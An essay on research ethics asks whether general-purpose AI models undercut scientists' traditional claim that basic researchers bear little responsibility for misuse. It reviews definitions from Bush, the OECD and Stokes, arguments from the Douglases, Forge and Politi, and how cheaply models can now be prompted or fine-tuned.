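# Does general-purpose AI erase the line between basic research and applied harm?

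## Basic research, applied research and general-purpose models

People do basic research to gain knowledge or develop general methods, with no particular use in mind, and applied research to serve a particular practical use. Many scientists think this distinction matters morally. In their view, basic researchers bear little or no responsibility for what others later do with their results, because they don't choose those uses and can't predict them, while people who build an application are responsible for much more of what it does.

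General-purpose AI models challenge that view. Developers train these models on broad data, and the models can do many different tasks. The developers often have no single use in mind, and in that way they resemble basic researchers. But a stranger can put the finished model to a harmful use with a one-sentence instruction, without any further research. Whether the basic researcher's exemption covers these developers, or the researchers whose published methods the models use, depends on what distinguished basic from applied research in the first place.

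### Where the definitions come from

The engineer Vannevar Bush popularized the modern distinction between basic and applied research. Bush ran the US government's wartime research office, and in July 1945 he sent the president a report, *Science The Endless Frontier*, arguing that the government should keep funding science in peacetime. Bush (1945) described basic research as "performed without thought of practical ends" and as yielding general knowledge of nature and its laws. This knowledge helps with many practical problems without completely solving any of them, and applied research provides the complete answers. Bush also wrote that some basic projects will certainly lead to something useful, but nobody can accurately predict what any one project will lead to. He was arguing for public funding and for letting universities and institutes control what they studied, not for excusing researchers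 from moral responsibility. But the same unpredictability makes it seem unfair to blame a researcher for a particular use of their work.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which governments use to measure research spending, describes basic research as work done primarily to acquire new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also done to acquire new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. A third category, experimental development, covers systematic work on new or better products and processes. In computer science, the OECD's example of basic research is the study of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data. Its example of applied research is the study of how spammers operate, with the aim of reducing spam. A start-up that turns researchers' code into a marketing product is doing experimental development.

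Two refinements in the manual matter for AI. The OECD recognises "oriented" basic research, which people expect to help solve a broad kind of problem, such as saving energy, though they have no specific use in mind. It also says that the three categories do not form a sequence, because basic research can lead directly to a new product.

The US Department of Defense separates basic research from applied research in its budget, as categories 6.1 and 6.2. Its financial management regulation, *DoD 7000.14-R*, defines 6.1 as study aimed at fundamental understanding "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", and 6.2 as study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need". The 6.1 definition also confines the work to fields related to long-term national security needs. A mathematician on a 6.1 grant may therefore have no use in mind while the department funding her has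 a general one. The definition leaves open whose purpose counts, and researchers can exploit that ambiguity. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes the distinction as a source of "moral wiggle room" for scientists deciding whether to accept military funding.

The best-known objection to this came from the political scientist Donald Stokes, who thought Bush's readers had treated a remark as a definition. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes argued that Bush considered research basic if it sought more general laws, and that researchers can seek such laws while also caring about use. Stokes's main example was Louis Pasteur, who in his mature work wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level and to use that understanding against silkworm disease, anthrax in sheep, wine spoilage and rabies. A single scale from basic to applied would have to place this work at both ends.

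Stokes therefore replaced the scale with two separate questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the structure of the atom and had no use in mind, while Thomas Edison wanted commercial electric light and did not seek fundamental understanding. Pasteur sought both understanding and use, and Stokes called his kind of work "use-inspired basic research". Stokes also doubted that knowledge flows only from basic research to use. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of surfaces that scientists had never seen until General Electric and other firms manufactured them in electronic components. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) points out that in AI research, too, theory feeds products and products in use raise new scientific questions. The White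 House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026) is a deliberate successor to Bush's report. According to Cobb (2026), in *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"*, it describes the old pipeline from basic research to use as having become more circular.

### Purpose, distance and output

Stokes's objection complicates the line without proving that there is none. The word "line" combines three differences, each of which could matter to responsibility in its own way.

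*Purpose* is what the researcher is trying to achieve. *Distance* is how much remains to be done before anybody can use the result for a given end. The applied step is the research, engineering and spending still needed to get there, so a longer applied step means a greater distance. *Output* is what the work produces, which may be knowledge, such as a theorem or a paper, or a working thing that somebody can operate.

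In much of twentieth-century science, research that aimed at understanding was also published and far from practical use. A university physicist might publish a paper on something he wanted to understand, with much work remaining before anyone could build a machine from it. The word "basic" could therefore describe all three features, though research can have one without the others.

Pasteur separates purpose from output. He wanted healthy silkworms and unspoiled wine, and what he left behind included a new branch of science.

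Research with no practical aim can still be close to harmful use. Suppose a mathematician who cares only about the beauty of numbers finds a fast way to factor very large ones on an ordinary computer, and publishes it. Her purpose is as pure as Bohr's and her output is a proof on paper. But much of the world's encryption relies on factoring being hard, so a competent programmer could start reading other people's messages within days.

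In 1942 Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. His reactor worked, but as Forge (2008) observes in *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, it was only the first step in making plutonium, and so a long way from a bomb. Forge uses the case to argue that we cannot tell from the content of research whether it is pure or applied, since the same experiment confirmed important theoretical work in nuclear physics and in another period would have been published immediately. Forge instead distinguishes the two by the aim of the project, which its setting defines.

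Others classify research by its use. Shaw (2022), in *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, notes that grant reviewers do not care what researchers think they are doing, and that a more objective definition looks at whether the research is good for advancing our understanding of nature or for informing practice. Shaw doubts that even this version of the distinction holds outside "urgent science", such as research on climate refugees. The OECD sorts projects by the expected use of their results. As a guide, it treats a project as more applied the sooner it will lead to something people can apply, and as more basic the broader the range of fields in which they might apply it.

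### What makes a model general

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. During *training*, a computer gradually adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. For most of the history of commercial AI, developers trained each model for one job. For example, they might collect past loan applications, note which borrowers repaid, and train a model that could only predict repayment.

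*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats the way general-purpose models are trained as their most distinctive feature. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. A developer hides words in a vast quantity of text and trains the model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for translating, summarising, writing code and much else that nobody trained it to do. Image models learn from a different exercise based on the same principle. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by this training method and partly by the result, a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

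People adapt such a model mainly by fine-tuning or prompting it. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a small dataset, which changes the parameters slightly and improves the model at a specific task, such as drawing in one artist's style. Wang and colleagues stress that the person who fine-tunes a model need not know how its original developers built it, and that those developers need not know that anyone is fine-tuning it or why. In *prompting*, the user types an instruction in ordinary language and the model produces a matching output, with no change to its parameters.

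On the OECD's two questions, a general-purpose model resembles both fundamental research and a finished product. Its range of possible uses is about as broad as it could be, as with fundamental research, but it can be used immediately, like a finished product. The dispute stems from this combination. Breadth used to be evidence that a result was far from being used, because a result that might serve a hundred purposes usually served none of them yet.

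It also helps to distinguish the method, the model and the service. The *method* is a published technique that a reader can learn from a paper. The *model* is what a developer gets by applying methods to data with a great deal of computing. In practice, it is a set of files containing the parameters. The *service* is the product through which people use the model, such as a website or an app. Hundreds of models can use the same method and hundreds of services can use the same model, and different people or organizations often control them. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user gives it instructions.

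The layers differ in how much control anyone keeps. A company running a service can refuse a request or close an account. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on its own servers, but cannot take back copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw a method once other people have read it.

### One image in five links

Suppose researchers publish a paper on a new way to generate images. They add random noise to pictures, train a network to remove it, and find that the network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. A company uses the method to train a model on a huge collection of captioned photographs and releases the model to the public. A man who has never read a technical paper gives the model a photograph of a woman he knows and asks for a sexual image of her. He posts the result, and others share it. People have misused real image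 models in this way.

The last two links plainly involve use, so they can be called "applied" even though they are not research.

| Link | Purpose | Distance from the fake image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method paper | Basic: a general technique | Basic: others must still gather data, then train and release a model | Basic: knowledge |
| Training the model | Disputed: many uses in view, no particular one | Applied: one request away for anyone who has access | Applied: a working thing |
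| Releasing it | Applied: the company wants people to use it | Applied: one request away for the public | Applied: a working thing in other people's hands |
| The man's request | Applied: one particular picture | Applied: no step left | Applied: the picture itself |
| The spread | Applied: to show the picture to others | Applied: no step left | Applied: more copies |

Whether one goes by purpose, output or distance, the paper is basic and the request is applied. How to classify training depends on which of the three one uses. Its defenders can point to purpose, since the company was no more thinking of this picture than Bohr was of a bomb, and the OECD's phrase about having no *particular* use in view fits a general model rather well. Its critics can point to output and distance, since the company made a machine that would produce the picture on request. Both descriptions are accurate, so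 studying the definitions more closely won't settle the dispute. The answer depends on which of the three differences excused basic researchers in the first place.

Release is harder to classify than the table suggests. A company that sells access has uses in mind because it wants customers, but a university group may put the same files online so that other scientists can check its results. The group's purpose is then basic research, yet the man with the photograph can use the model just as easily. The same people may also be responsible for several links. Machine learning researchers often publish the code and trained files alongside the paper, so one team supplies the method, the model and the release on the same day.

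The narrower question about responsibility is whether the makers of general-purpose models, who train and release them, lose the exemption that basic researchers have claimed. The broader question is whether the researchers who developed the underlying methods lose it too.

An older argument about machine learning shows why method papers and general-purpose models need separate answers. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) argues that restricting foundational research makes no sense because machine learning has countless uses, and that if anything must be restricted, it should be narrow applied strands such as synthetic media (artificially generated images, audio and video). The argument is about what to forbid, not whom to blame, but it assumes that general research and image-faking research are separate projects, so that one can stop the second and leave the first alone. That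 may still be true of method papers, but a general image model combines both projects in one set of files.

Someone can say yes to the smaller question and no to the larger one, and draw the new line between the paper and the trained model. Anyone who says yes to both has to explain why responsibility extends to the researchers who wrote the image paper but not to the statisticians whose theorems they used.

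## The argument that basic researchers may ignore misuse

Scientists have mostly claimed this exemption in passing, in lectures, essays and testimony, and their claims differ. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, went furthest in a 1947 essay. He wrote that the attempt to understand nature takes everything people have, so whoever attempts it "can dare to accept no handicaps", and he called limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter "unthinkable". In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) interprets Bridgman as asking that scientists be free to choose the direction of their own work and not have to consider what it may lead to outside science.

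The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin relied on a boundary between science and technology. When *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, he objected that missile-building was technology and engineering, and that the use and misuse of knowledge were "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Douglas reads the remark as implying that scientists may choose their projects on scientific grounds alone.

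Marie Curie made a gentler claim in a talk at Vassar College. When radium was discovered, she said, nobody knew that it would prove useful in hospitals, and she concluded that people must do scientific work "for itself, for the beauty of science", according to *May 14, 1921* (1921), the college's record of her visit. But Curie was defending research that promises no benefit, which is different from research that threatens harm. One can agree with her that a project need not promise anything useful and still think the people running it should consider an obvious danger.

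In 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, told a government board reviewing his security clearance that when people see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it after they have succeeded. The transcript in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, shows that he was explaining his advice on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the committee he chaired had opposed an all-out effort to build one, and two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". By early 1951 the physicists knew much more about how to make it work, and after that, Oppenheimer said, the committee's reports on the bomb never again mentioned the moral and political issues. Thomas Douglas thinks he meant the remark partly as an excuse. Even so,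 it is poor support for an exemption for basic research, because Oppenheimer was talking about weapons design and describing how a good technical idea had led people to neglect the moral questions.

In a 1947 lecture, printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), Oppenheimer said that no scientist can hope to evaluate what his work will finally produce for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought doing so had been ineffective and always would be. A scientist's true responsibility, he said, was to "the integrity and vigor of his science". But he also said that physicists "have known sin", since the physics behind the bomb had come straight out of their laboratories and journals, and that perhaps they ought not to be free of that concern.

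Some of his contemporaries drew the opposite conclusion from the bomb. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1947) wrote in an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act", and that scientists had to reconsider their custom of giving it to everyone who asked.

### Full and Restricted Isolationism

Thomas Douglas turns the exemption into a testable claim. He begins with the dual-use problem, in which someone is considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge, other people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. One response is a *use assessment*, which means working out how people are likely to use the knowledge and deciding partly on that basis. Another is to change the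 situation, for example by first finding a way to prevent the misuse. Scientific isolationists do neither, because they think scientists may decide what to study or publish without weighing how people will use the knowledge.

Isolationism is easy to confuse with *scientific libertarianism*, the view that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own aims. Vannevar Bush moved from one to the other in consecutive sentences of his 1945 report. A libertarian can object when a government censors a paper on a dangerous virus, but libertarianism doesn't help an author who is free to publish decide whether to do so.

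*Full Isolationism* is the strongest version. It exempts everyone, including scientists, universities, funders and governments, from any duty to assess the likely uses of the knowledge at stake in any project. *Restricted Isolationism* exempts only individual researchers and research groups, so a government or a funder may still have the duty. Thomas Douglas allows that Curie, Guillemin and Oppenheimer may have meant only the restricted version, since none of them explicitly extended the exemption to governments.

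Thomas Douglas puts the burden of proof on the isolationist by comparing scientific knowledge with other tools that people can use well or badly. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider the risk of misuse before making a weapon or selling it to a particular customer. They think the same about firms whose components mostly go into harmless products but can also go into weapons, and about firms whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. Anyone who wants to treat scientific knowledge differently must therefore explain why. Arms manufacturers sometimes reply that they neither intend the misuse nor carry it out. Douglas accepts that this may weaken their duty to consider the risk of misuse, but not that it removes the duty in every case.

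The comparison is loosest for published work, because an author cannot turn away a suspicious reader as a manufacturer can turn away a suspicious customer. But this hardly helps the isolationist, because it makes the decision to publish more important. After publication, the author cannot keep the knowledge from a particular reader.

### Knowledge as a good in itself

One argument for Full Isolationism is that knowledge is valuable in itself, and that a research project is permissible whenever the knowledge it will produce has enough of this value. It would follow that nobody needs to ask how the knowledge will be used, and that asking might distract people from the value that matters.

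Thomas Douglas replies that the second premise does not follow from the first. If knowledge has value in itself and also does good or harm through its uses, the natural conclusion is that both matter. The isolationist needs the value of knowledge to override all other values. In that case, societies ought to pay for health care, education and defence only so far as these help science. Heather Douglas makes the same point with a harsher example. If truth overrode everything else, parents would hand their children to scientists for tests of toxic chemicals, since controlled experiments on people may be the only way to understand fully what those chemicals do.

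The argument still has some appeal. George Harrison, dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Physics Today that laymen need to learn that nobody can pick and choose among the truths science uncovers. The biologist Jacques Monod argued that committing to objective knowledge is itself an ethical choice. *The 'ethic of knowledge' and responsible science* (2021) finds Monod's idea in the way scientific experts respond to racists who cite genetics. When experts call this "misuse", they treat sound knowledge as ethically good and the racism as a departure from it. Monod may be right about how scientists should establish their results, but that leaves open whether they should pursue or publish a particular result that somebody is likely to use for harm.

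### The claim that nobody can predict the uses

The second argument for Full Isolationism is based on uncertainty. Researchers cannot know in advance what they will find, or they would not need to look. Even when they have a finding, its uses depend on who takes it up and on circumstances that nobody can predict. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this "double unpredictability". Isolationists add that nobody has a duty to attempt a forecast that would be worthless or would take more effort than it was worth.

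The philosopher John Forge answered Polanyi in his book *The Responsible Scientist* (2008). According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of the book, Forge rejects the first part of Polanyi's argument outright. Scientists rely on nuclei, compounds and viruses behaving predictably, and they usually expect their findings to fit the theory they already accept. Patent applicants even have to foresee an application to succeed. The patent example favors his case, though, because people who apply for patents already have a use in mind. Forge partly concedes the second part, because the outcome does seem unpredictable when several streams of science and technology come together in a genuine innovation. He concludes that scientists can sometimes be expected to see where their research will lead, but not always.

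Researchers also face less uncertainty when they publish than when they start a project, because by then they know what they have found. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, describes Australian scientists who altered the mousepox virus to see what would happen, and found that the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. They reported the work at a conference and in a journal. Perhaps they could not have predicted the result, but Koepsell thinks that once it was known, it was obvious that somebody could try something similar with smallpox, a related virus that infects people. So even someone who accepts Polanyi's argument as a defense of the experiment would need a different argument to defend publishing the result.

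Thomas Douglas answers the claim that forecasts are worthless by imagining a result in nuclear physics or synthetic biology with a clear route to a weapon, and a terrorist group known to want one. Misuse is more likely there than where no such route or group exists, so a forecast has at least some predictive value. He takes more seriously the objection that scientists who assessed the uses of every experiment would have much less time for science. But a specialist agency could do most of the assessment, and in many cases a rule of thumb would be enough, such as that research with obvious applications in war is more likely than other research to be used by the military. He also points out that a government deciding whether to let firms arm rebels in a civil war faces great uncertainty about where the weapons will end up, and few people would let it ignore the question.

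These replies show that researchers sometimes have a duty to look ahead, but not that they are to blame for every harm that follows. A researcher can look carefully and still miss what a stranger will do with a result decades later, and unpredictability is then a good excuse. The excuse is strongest when the most applied work is needed to turn the result into something harmful.

### Leaving misuse to the regulators

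Isolationists have a stronger case for the restricted version. One argument is that someone else would soon have made the same discovery, so one scientist's restraint achieves nothing. Thomas Douglas finds more promise in an argument from the *division of moral labour*. On this view, a society meets its moral goals more efficiently by giving different duties to different people and institutions.

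John Rawls, the American political philosopher, applied this idea to economic justice. He gave society's main institutions, which he called the basic structure, the task of keeping the distribution of wealth and opportunity fair. Individuals and associations follow the rules that apply to them and otherwise pursue their own ends, knowing that the institutions will make the necessary corrections. Ordinary morality has similar arrangements. A lawyer argues for the client and leaves it to the court system to produce just verdicts overall. A doctor does the best for their own patient while a health authority decides how to share out scarce treatments. Some people would say that a shopkeeper may cut prices to drive out a new competitor, without weighing the harm to that competitor, because the government regulates the market for the common good.

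Applied to science, the argument is that somebody should assess how people might misuse new knowledge, but governments and expert bodies can do this more efficiently than scientists, so scientists may pursue the truth as hard as they like within the rules those bodies set. The claim about efficiency is plausible. Leaving the assessment to these bodies would avoid duplicate work, give the task to people with expertise in security and ethics, and let one judgment cover a whole kind of research.

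Bronowski (1956), in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, offered a democratic reason for a similar division. He argued that people who tell scientists they should not have invented or disclosed something are asking them to make decisions that belong to the nation. His example of a scientist who made such a decision himself was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. But Bronowski approved of telling an elected head of government about a discovery of public importance, and a scientist who does that has already thought about how people might use it. His argument limits what scientists may decide alone, but it does not excuse them from thinking about misuse.

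Thomas Douglas raises two objections to the division of labour between scientists and regulators. The first is that it is an ideal that works only if both sides do their part. A defence lawyer may concentrate on the client only because a prosecutor is arguing the other side. When Douglas wrote, in 2014, regulators often didn't check for misuse. The United States had a board that advised on publishing risky microbiology, but research ethics committees generally looked at how a project treated its human subjects, not at what strangers might do with the results. Research without human subjects usually got no ethical review at all, and most funders considered a project's good uses but not its bad ones.

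His second objection applies even if regulators do their job. Suppose regulators assess nearly all uses of research, but a scientist must make at least a quick check when there is a clear and severe risk of a terrible use that good regulation has not removed. Such cases are rare and the check is brief, so this would take very little of scientists' time, and it might prevent a disaster. It is hard to see how an arrangement in which scientists never assess uses could be more efficient.

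Only a much weaker exemption survives. In most cases, researchers need not consider how others might misuse their results, but they must in the rare cases of clear and severe risk. Thomas Douglas notes that this exemption will not help anyone escape a dual-use problem, because such problems normally arise only in those rare cases. Even this weaker exemption depends on regulators doing their part.

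Some also suspect that scientists drew the division to suit themselves. *The past and future of RRI* (2014), an article on responsible research and innovation, quotes Jerome Ravetz's aphorism, "Scientists take credit for penicillin, but Society takes the blame for the Bomb". The article accepts that such a division might work better overall, but asks why it would be a good one and says that developments since the 1970s have been undermining the usual justification.

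### Recklessness, negligence and the price of the exemption

Heather Douglas had asked in 2003 whether scientists could hand the duty over at all. She distinguishes *general responsibilities*, which everyone has as a moral agent, from *role responsibilities*, which come with a position. A role usually adds duties without removing any, as when somebody becomes a parent. Occasionally a role removes a general duty. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime need not report it, though other people would have to. The lawyer is exempt only because the justice system has a rigid structure that gives somebody else the job of uncovering crimes. Bridgman and others have assumed that the role of scientist also removes a general duty.

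Everyone's general responsibilities include not being reckless or negligent. As the philosopher Joel Feinberg defines these terms, a *reckless* person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk to themselves or others, while a *negligent* person creates such a risk without knowing it but is at fault for not knowing. Some risks are reasonable. A driver may be justified in speeding through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital, but is not justified in speeding for fun.

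Her main example is a man who sets fire to his field in a dry summer to clear the brush. If he never thinks about how to control the fire, and it spreads to his neighbours' land, he is negligent. If he knows it may spread, decides not to care and lights it anyway, he is reckless. The damage is the same in both cases, and he is responsible for it even though he intended only to clear his own field.

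Applying this to scientists requires deciding how much foresight to expect of them. The usual legal test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Heather Douglas thinks it may be easier to apply to a scientist than to an ordinary citizen. Scientists work in close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their research, and they write papers partly to persuade one another that the work matters. So one can often find out what a researcher's colleagues had noticed, and therefore what the researcher should have noticed.

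She argues that the role of scientist does not cancel these duties. Knowledge is not a supreme value, and no institution is ready to do the scientist's share of the thinking. Outsiders may be able to regulate a technology, but they have little control over the effects of knowledge itself, which can change how people see themselves as soon as they learn it. Scientists also make many of the choices with social consequences during the research, when they adjust a method or interpret ambiguous data, and a reader of the final paper may never learn of them.

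If a society nevertheless tried to relieve scientists of the duty, reviewing each project at the start, as ethics boards do, would not be enough, because research takes directions nobody planned. Overseers would have to follow each project throughout and have the power to change the scientists' decisions. That would destroy scientific autonomy, so scientists must either carry the duty themselves or give up the freedom to direct their own work. Bridgman wanted to be both free of the duty and free to direct his work, which this argument rules out.

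She thinks the vast majority of research should continue, that only very unusual circumstances could justify forbidding a line of inquiry, and that scientists can share some of the burden through public discussion. She wants them to slow down where necessary, as a careful driver does.

Heather Douglas's examples are more convincing about accidents than about misuse. She praises Hans Bethe, who checked before the first atomic test that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and the biologists who paused early genetic engineering work and met at Asilomar, in California, to find ways of making it safe. In both cases the scientists were worried about what their own work might do directly. The burning field is similar, since nobody else chooses to spread the fire. A scientist whose finding is misused by others is more like a farmer who explains brush-burning to a stranger, who then uses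 the method to burn down a neighbour's barn. Douglas clearly means her principle to cover such cases, because she asks scientists to weigh the harms that new knowledge could lead to. But the burning-field example does not settle whether the stranger's choice reduces the farmer's responsibility.

### Forge, and the exemption moved to the group

Forge denies that scientists can excuse themselves by calling their research basic. He thinks pure and applied research differ only in setting, not in content, and so cannot carry different sorts of responsibility. He judges scientists by whether they were in a position to know where the work might lead. He holds them responsible for what they intend and foresee, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. In his view, they cannot plead that they never thought about the outside world, because they know that science affects people, not least from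 the promises of public benefit attached to the grants they depend on. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir object that Forge treats scientists as isolated individuals and neglects the institutional pressures on them. They also find his conclusion weak, since he says only that a scientist "may" be responsible for unforeseen outcomes.

Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, tries to relieve the individual scientist in another way, by arguing that research groups primarily bear the responsibilities of science. Individual scientists have to produce knowledge and also align it with what society needs, and nobody tells them which comes first. Some are bad at dealing with the public, and their careers seldom reward them for trying. A group can give different duties to different members. Politi quotes Heather Douglas's opposing view from 2021, that freedom and responsibility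 together "must rest with the individual scientist". Politi is also more confident about regulation than Thomas Douglas was, and says that professional codes and ethics committees already provide rules on dual use, though gaps may remain for innovative technologies.

This view resembles Restricted Isolationism but is easier to defend. A member of a well-run laboratory could leave questions of misuse to a colleague whose job was to ask them. The laboratory as a whole would still be responsible for those questions, and if nobody in it had that job, its members could not use Politi's argument as an excuse.

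### The four excuses

The traditional arguments rely on four facts about the basic researcher, and each might excuse on its own.

The researcher publishes the work, and someone else, called an intervening agent, freely decides to use it for harm. Guillemin's remark depends on this, since he held the politicians and engineers who come later responsible for misuse.

One argument is that researchers cannot foresee the harm. Polanyi built his case on this, as did Oppenheimer when he said that no scientist could hope to evaluate what his work would finally produce. Of the excuses for ignoring misuse, this one varies most in strength from one piece of research to another.

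The argument holds that researchers cannot control how their work is used. Even a researcher who foresees a misuse may be unable to stop it. Oppenheimer thought scientists' attempts to take responsibility for the fruits of their work would always be ineffective. But researchers do control whether and when they publish, even if they control nothing afterwards.

Basic researchers can argue that they intend no harm. By itself this is a weak excuse, since the man who burned his field did not intend the damage either. It counts for more with philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose.

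These facts aren't part of the definition of basic research. They usually accompanied it because turning a result into a weapon took other people, years of work and a lot of money, and nobody could predict or direct what those people would do. When a result takes little work to apply, a researcher may keep some of the excuses and lose others. The imagined mathematician who publishes a fast way to factor large numbers may intend no harm and have no control over her readers, but she can foresee quite precisely what some of them will do with it.

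## The argument that general-purpose models remove the applied step

For much of the twentieth century, a basic researcher whose work had contributed to some harm could list everything that other people had done in between. The makers of general-purpose models have a shorter list, and the case against them runs like this:

1. Basic researchers bore little responsibility for misuse because a long applied step, taken by other people, lay between their results and any harm.
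2. A person who wants to do harm with a general-purpose model needs little or no applied step.
3. So the makers of general-purpose models lose the basic researchers' excuse.

The conclusion follows only if the applied step itself excused basic researchers from responsibility for harm. In practice, that step supported four separate excuses, and shortening it mainly weakens one of them, the claim that nobody could foresee the harm.

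A maker may also be blameless when there is no applied step. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of the kitchen knife, which accounts for at least half of knife crimes. Anyone can hurt someone with a knife as soon as it leaves the shop, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest reserving the term "dual use" for technologies with which people could demonstrably do large-scale harm, through malice or carelessness. Makers who can't point to a separate applied step are therefore not automatically to blame, but they have to defend themselves on other grounds, such as the good their models do or the precautions they took.

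### Who holds the argument and who rejects it

Grinbaum and Adomaitis come closest to making this argument. They would classify research on powerful generative AI as *dual use research of concern*, a label American biosecurity officials use for life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to threaten health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Because of the word "directly", the label depends partly on how close the research is to a harmful use. A US advisory board listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose an AI counterpart for each. For example, their counterpart to changing the range of hosts a germ can infect is widening the range of people who can mount an attack, which they worry cheap models will do.

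They stop short of the argument's conclusion. They think researchers should not be liable for "anything and everything" a system might later do, and they compare a maker's limited responsibility to a parent's. They would divide responsibility among the people who design the model, choose its training data, build its controls, sell it and use it. Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They say that individuals can now replicate a foundation model, and cite Alpaca, a language model that a Stanford group made cheaply in 2023. But the group adapted a model that Meta had already trained, so Alpaca shows only that adapting an existing model is cheap.

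Others have raised a related worry about publishing. Computer security researchers often disclose software flaws so that the people who maintain the software can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers borrowed this habit without checking that it suits their field, where there may be no equivalent of a fix. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative conclusion that, as models become more capable, releasing them openly will probably help attackers more than defenders. That gives researchers a reason to think before publishing, but it doesn't establish how much blame they carry afterwards.

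*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* challenges the first premise instead, doubting that a long applied step was ever much of an excuse. Its main evidence is the wording of US military grant calls. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship invites "blue sky" research, then lists "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD" among its objectives. An Army call for work on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, mentions that it could help to target artillery. If researchers could read their funder's purposes in the grant call, they were never as far from the use as the word "basic" implied. On this view, the excuse was already weak, so general-purpose models take away less than the argument implies.

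Wang and colleagues argue against regulating the model itself, because a single rule would have to cover children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which raise quite different concerns. They would rather regulate particular uses and the whole chain of people and institutions through which a risk passes. This is a view about good law, and somebody could accept it and still blame a developer who released a model carelessly.

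### From fission to fine-tuning

How much the applied step has shrunk can be measured partly in time, money and workers. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. The United States tested the first atomic bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium. Although anyone could read about fission in a journal in 1939, only a rich government could use it to build a weapon.

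Someone who wants a general-purpose model to do something new usually asks it. Many services have a free version, and a subscription often costs about $20 a month. If prompting is not enough, fine-tuning is also cheap. The fine-tuned model Alpaca cost less than $600 to make. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a freely available model on 1,000 worked examples, after which it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen data-centre chips, or roughly $20 at rental prices. European Commission guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model when the modification uses a third of the original training computation, and this training used far less. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that people can fine-tune an image model to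 draw a particular person with as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

Holding back the best models does not lengthen the applied step by much. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), put the gap between the most advanced capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

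The contrast with fission is not quite fair, because the discovery of fission is better compared to a method such as the Transformer than to a trained model. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017. Brookings, in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, describes it as the product of basic research that companies put into their models almost immediately. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, which anyone could instruct in ordinary language, until November 2022, almost five and a half years later. That is not much less than the time from the discovery of fission to the bomb. Development also took a great deal of money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, a later model, had cost more than $100 million.

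So the applied step still exists, but developers now take most of it themselves, in advance and for every use at once. This is worse for them than the second premise implies. Basic researchers could say that other people had done the applied work, but a company that gathers the data, pays for the chips and trains the model until it follows instructions cannot, even if it has no particular use in mind.

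The comparison also mixes very different harms. The Manhattan Project produced a weapon that could destroy a city, while 15 minutes of fine-tuning produces fake pictures of one person. A fair comparison would measure how much work a model saves in causing the same harm. Making a convincing fake photograph once took editing skills and some hours, and now it takes a one-sentence prompt. Someone who wants to start an epidemic still has nearly all of the work to do. The second premise is therefore roughly true of the fake photograph and false of the epidemic, so anyone using the argument has to say which harm they mean.

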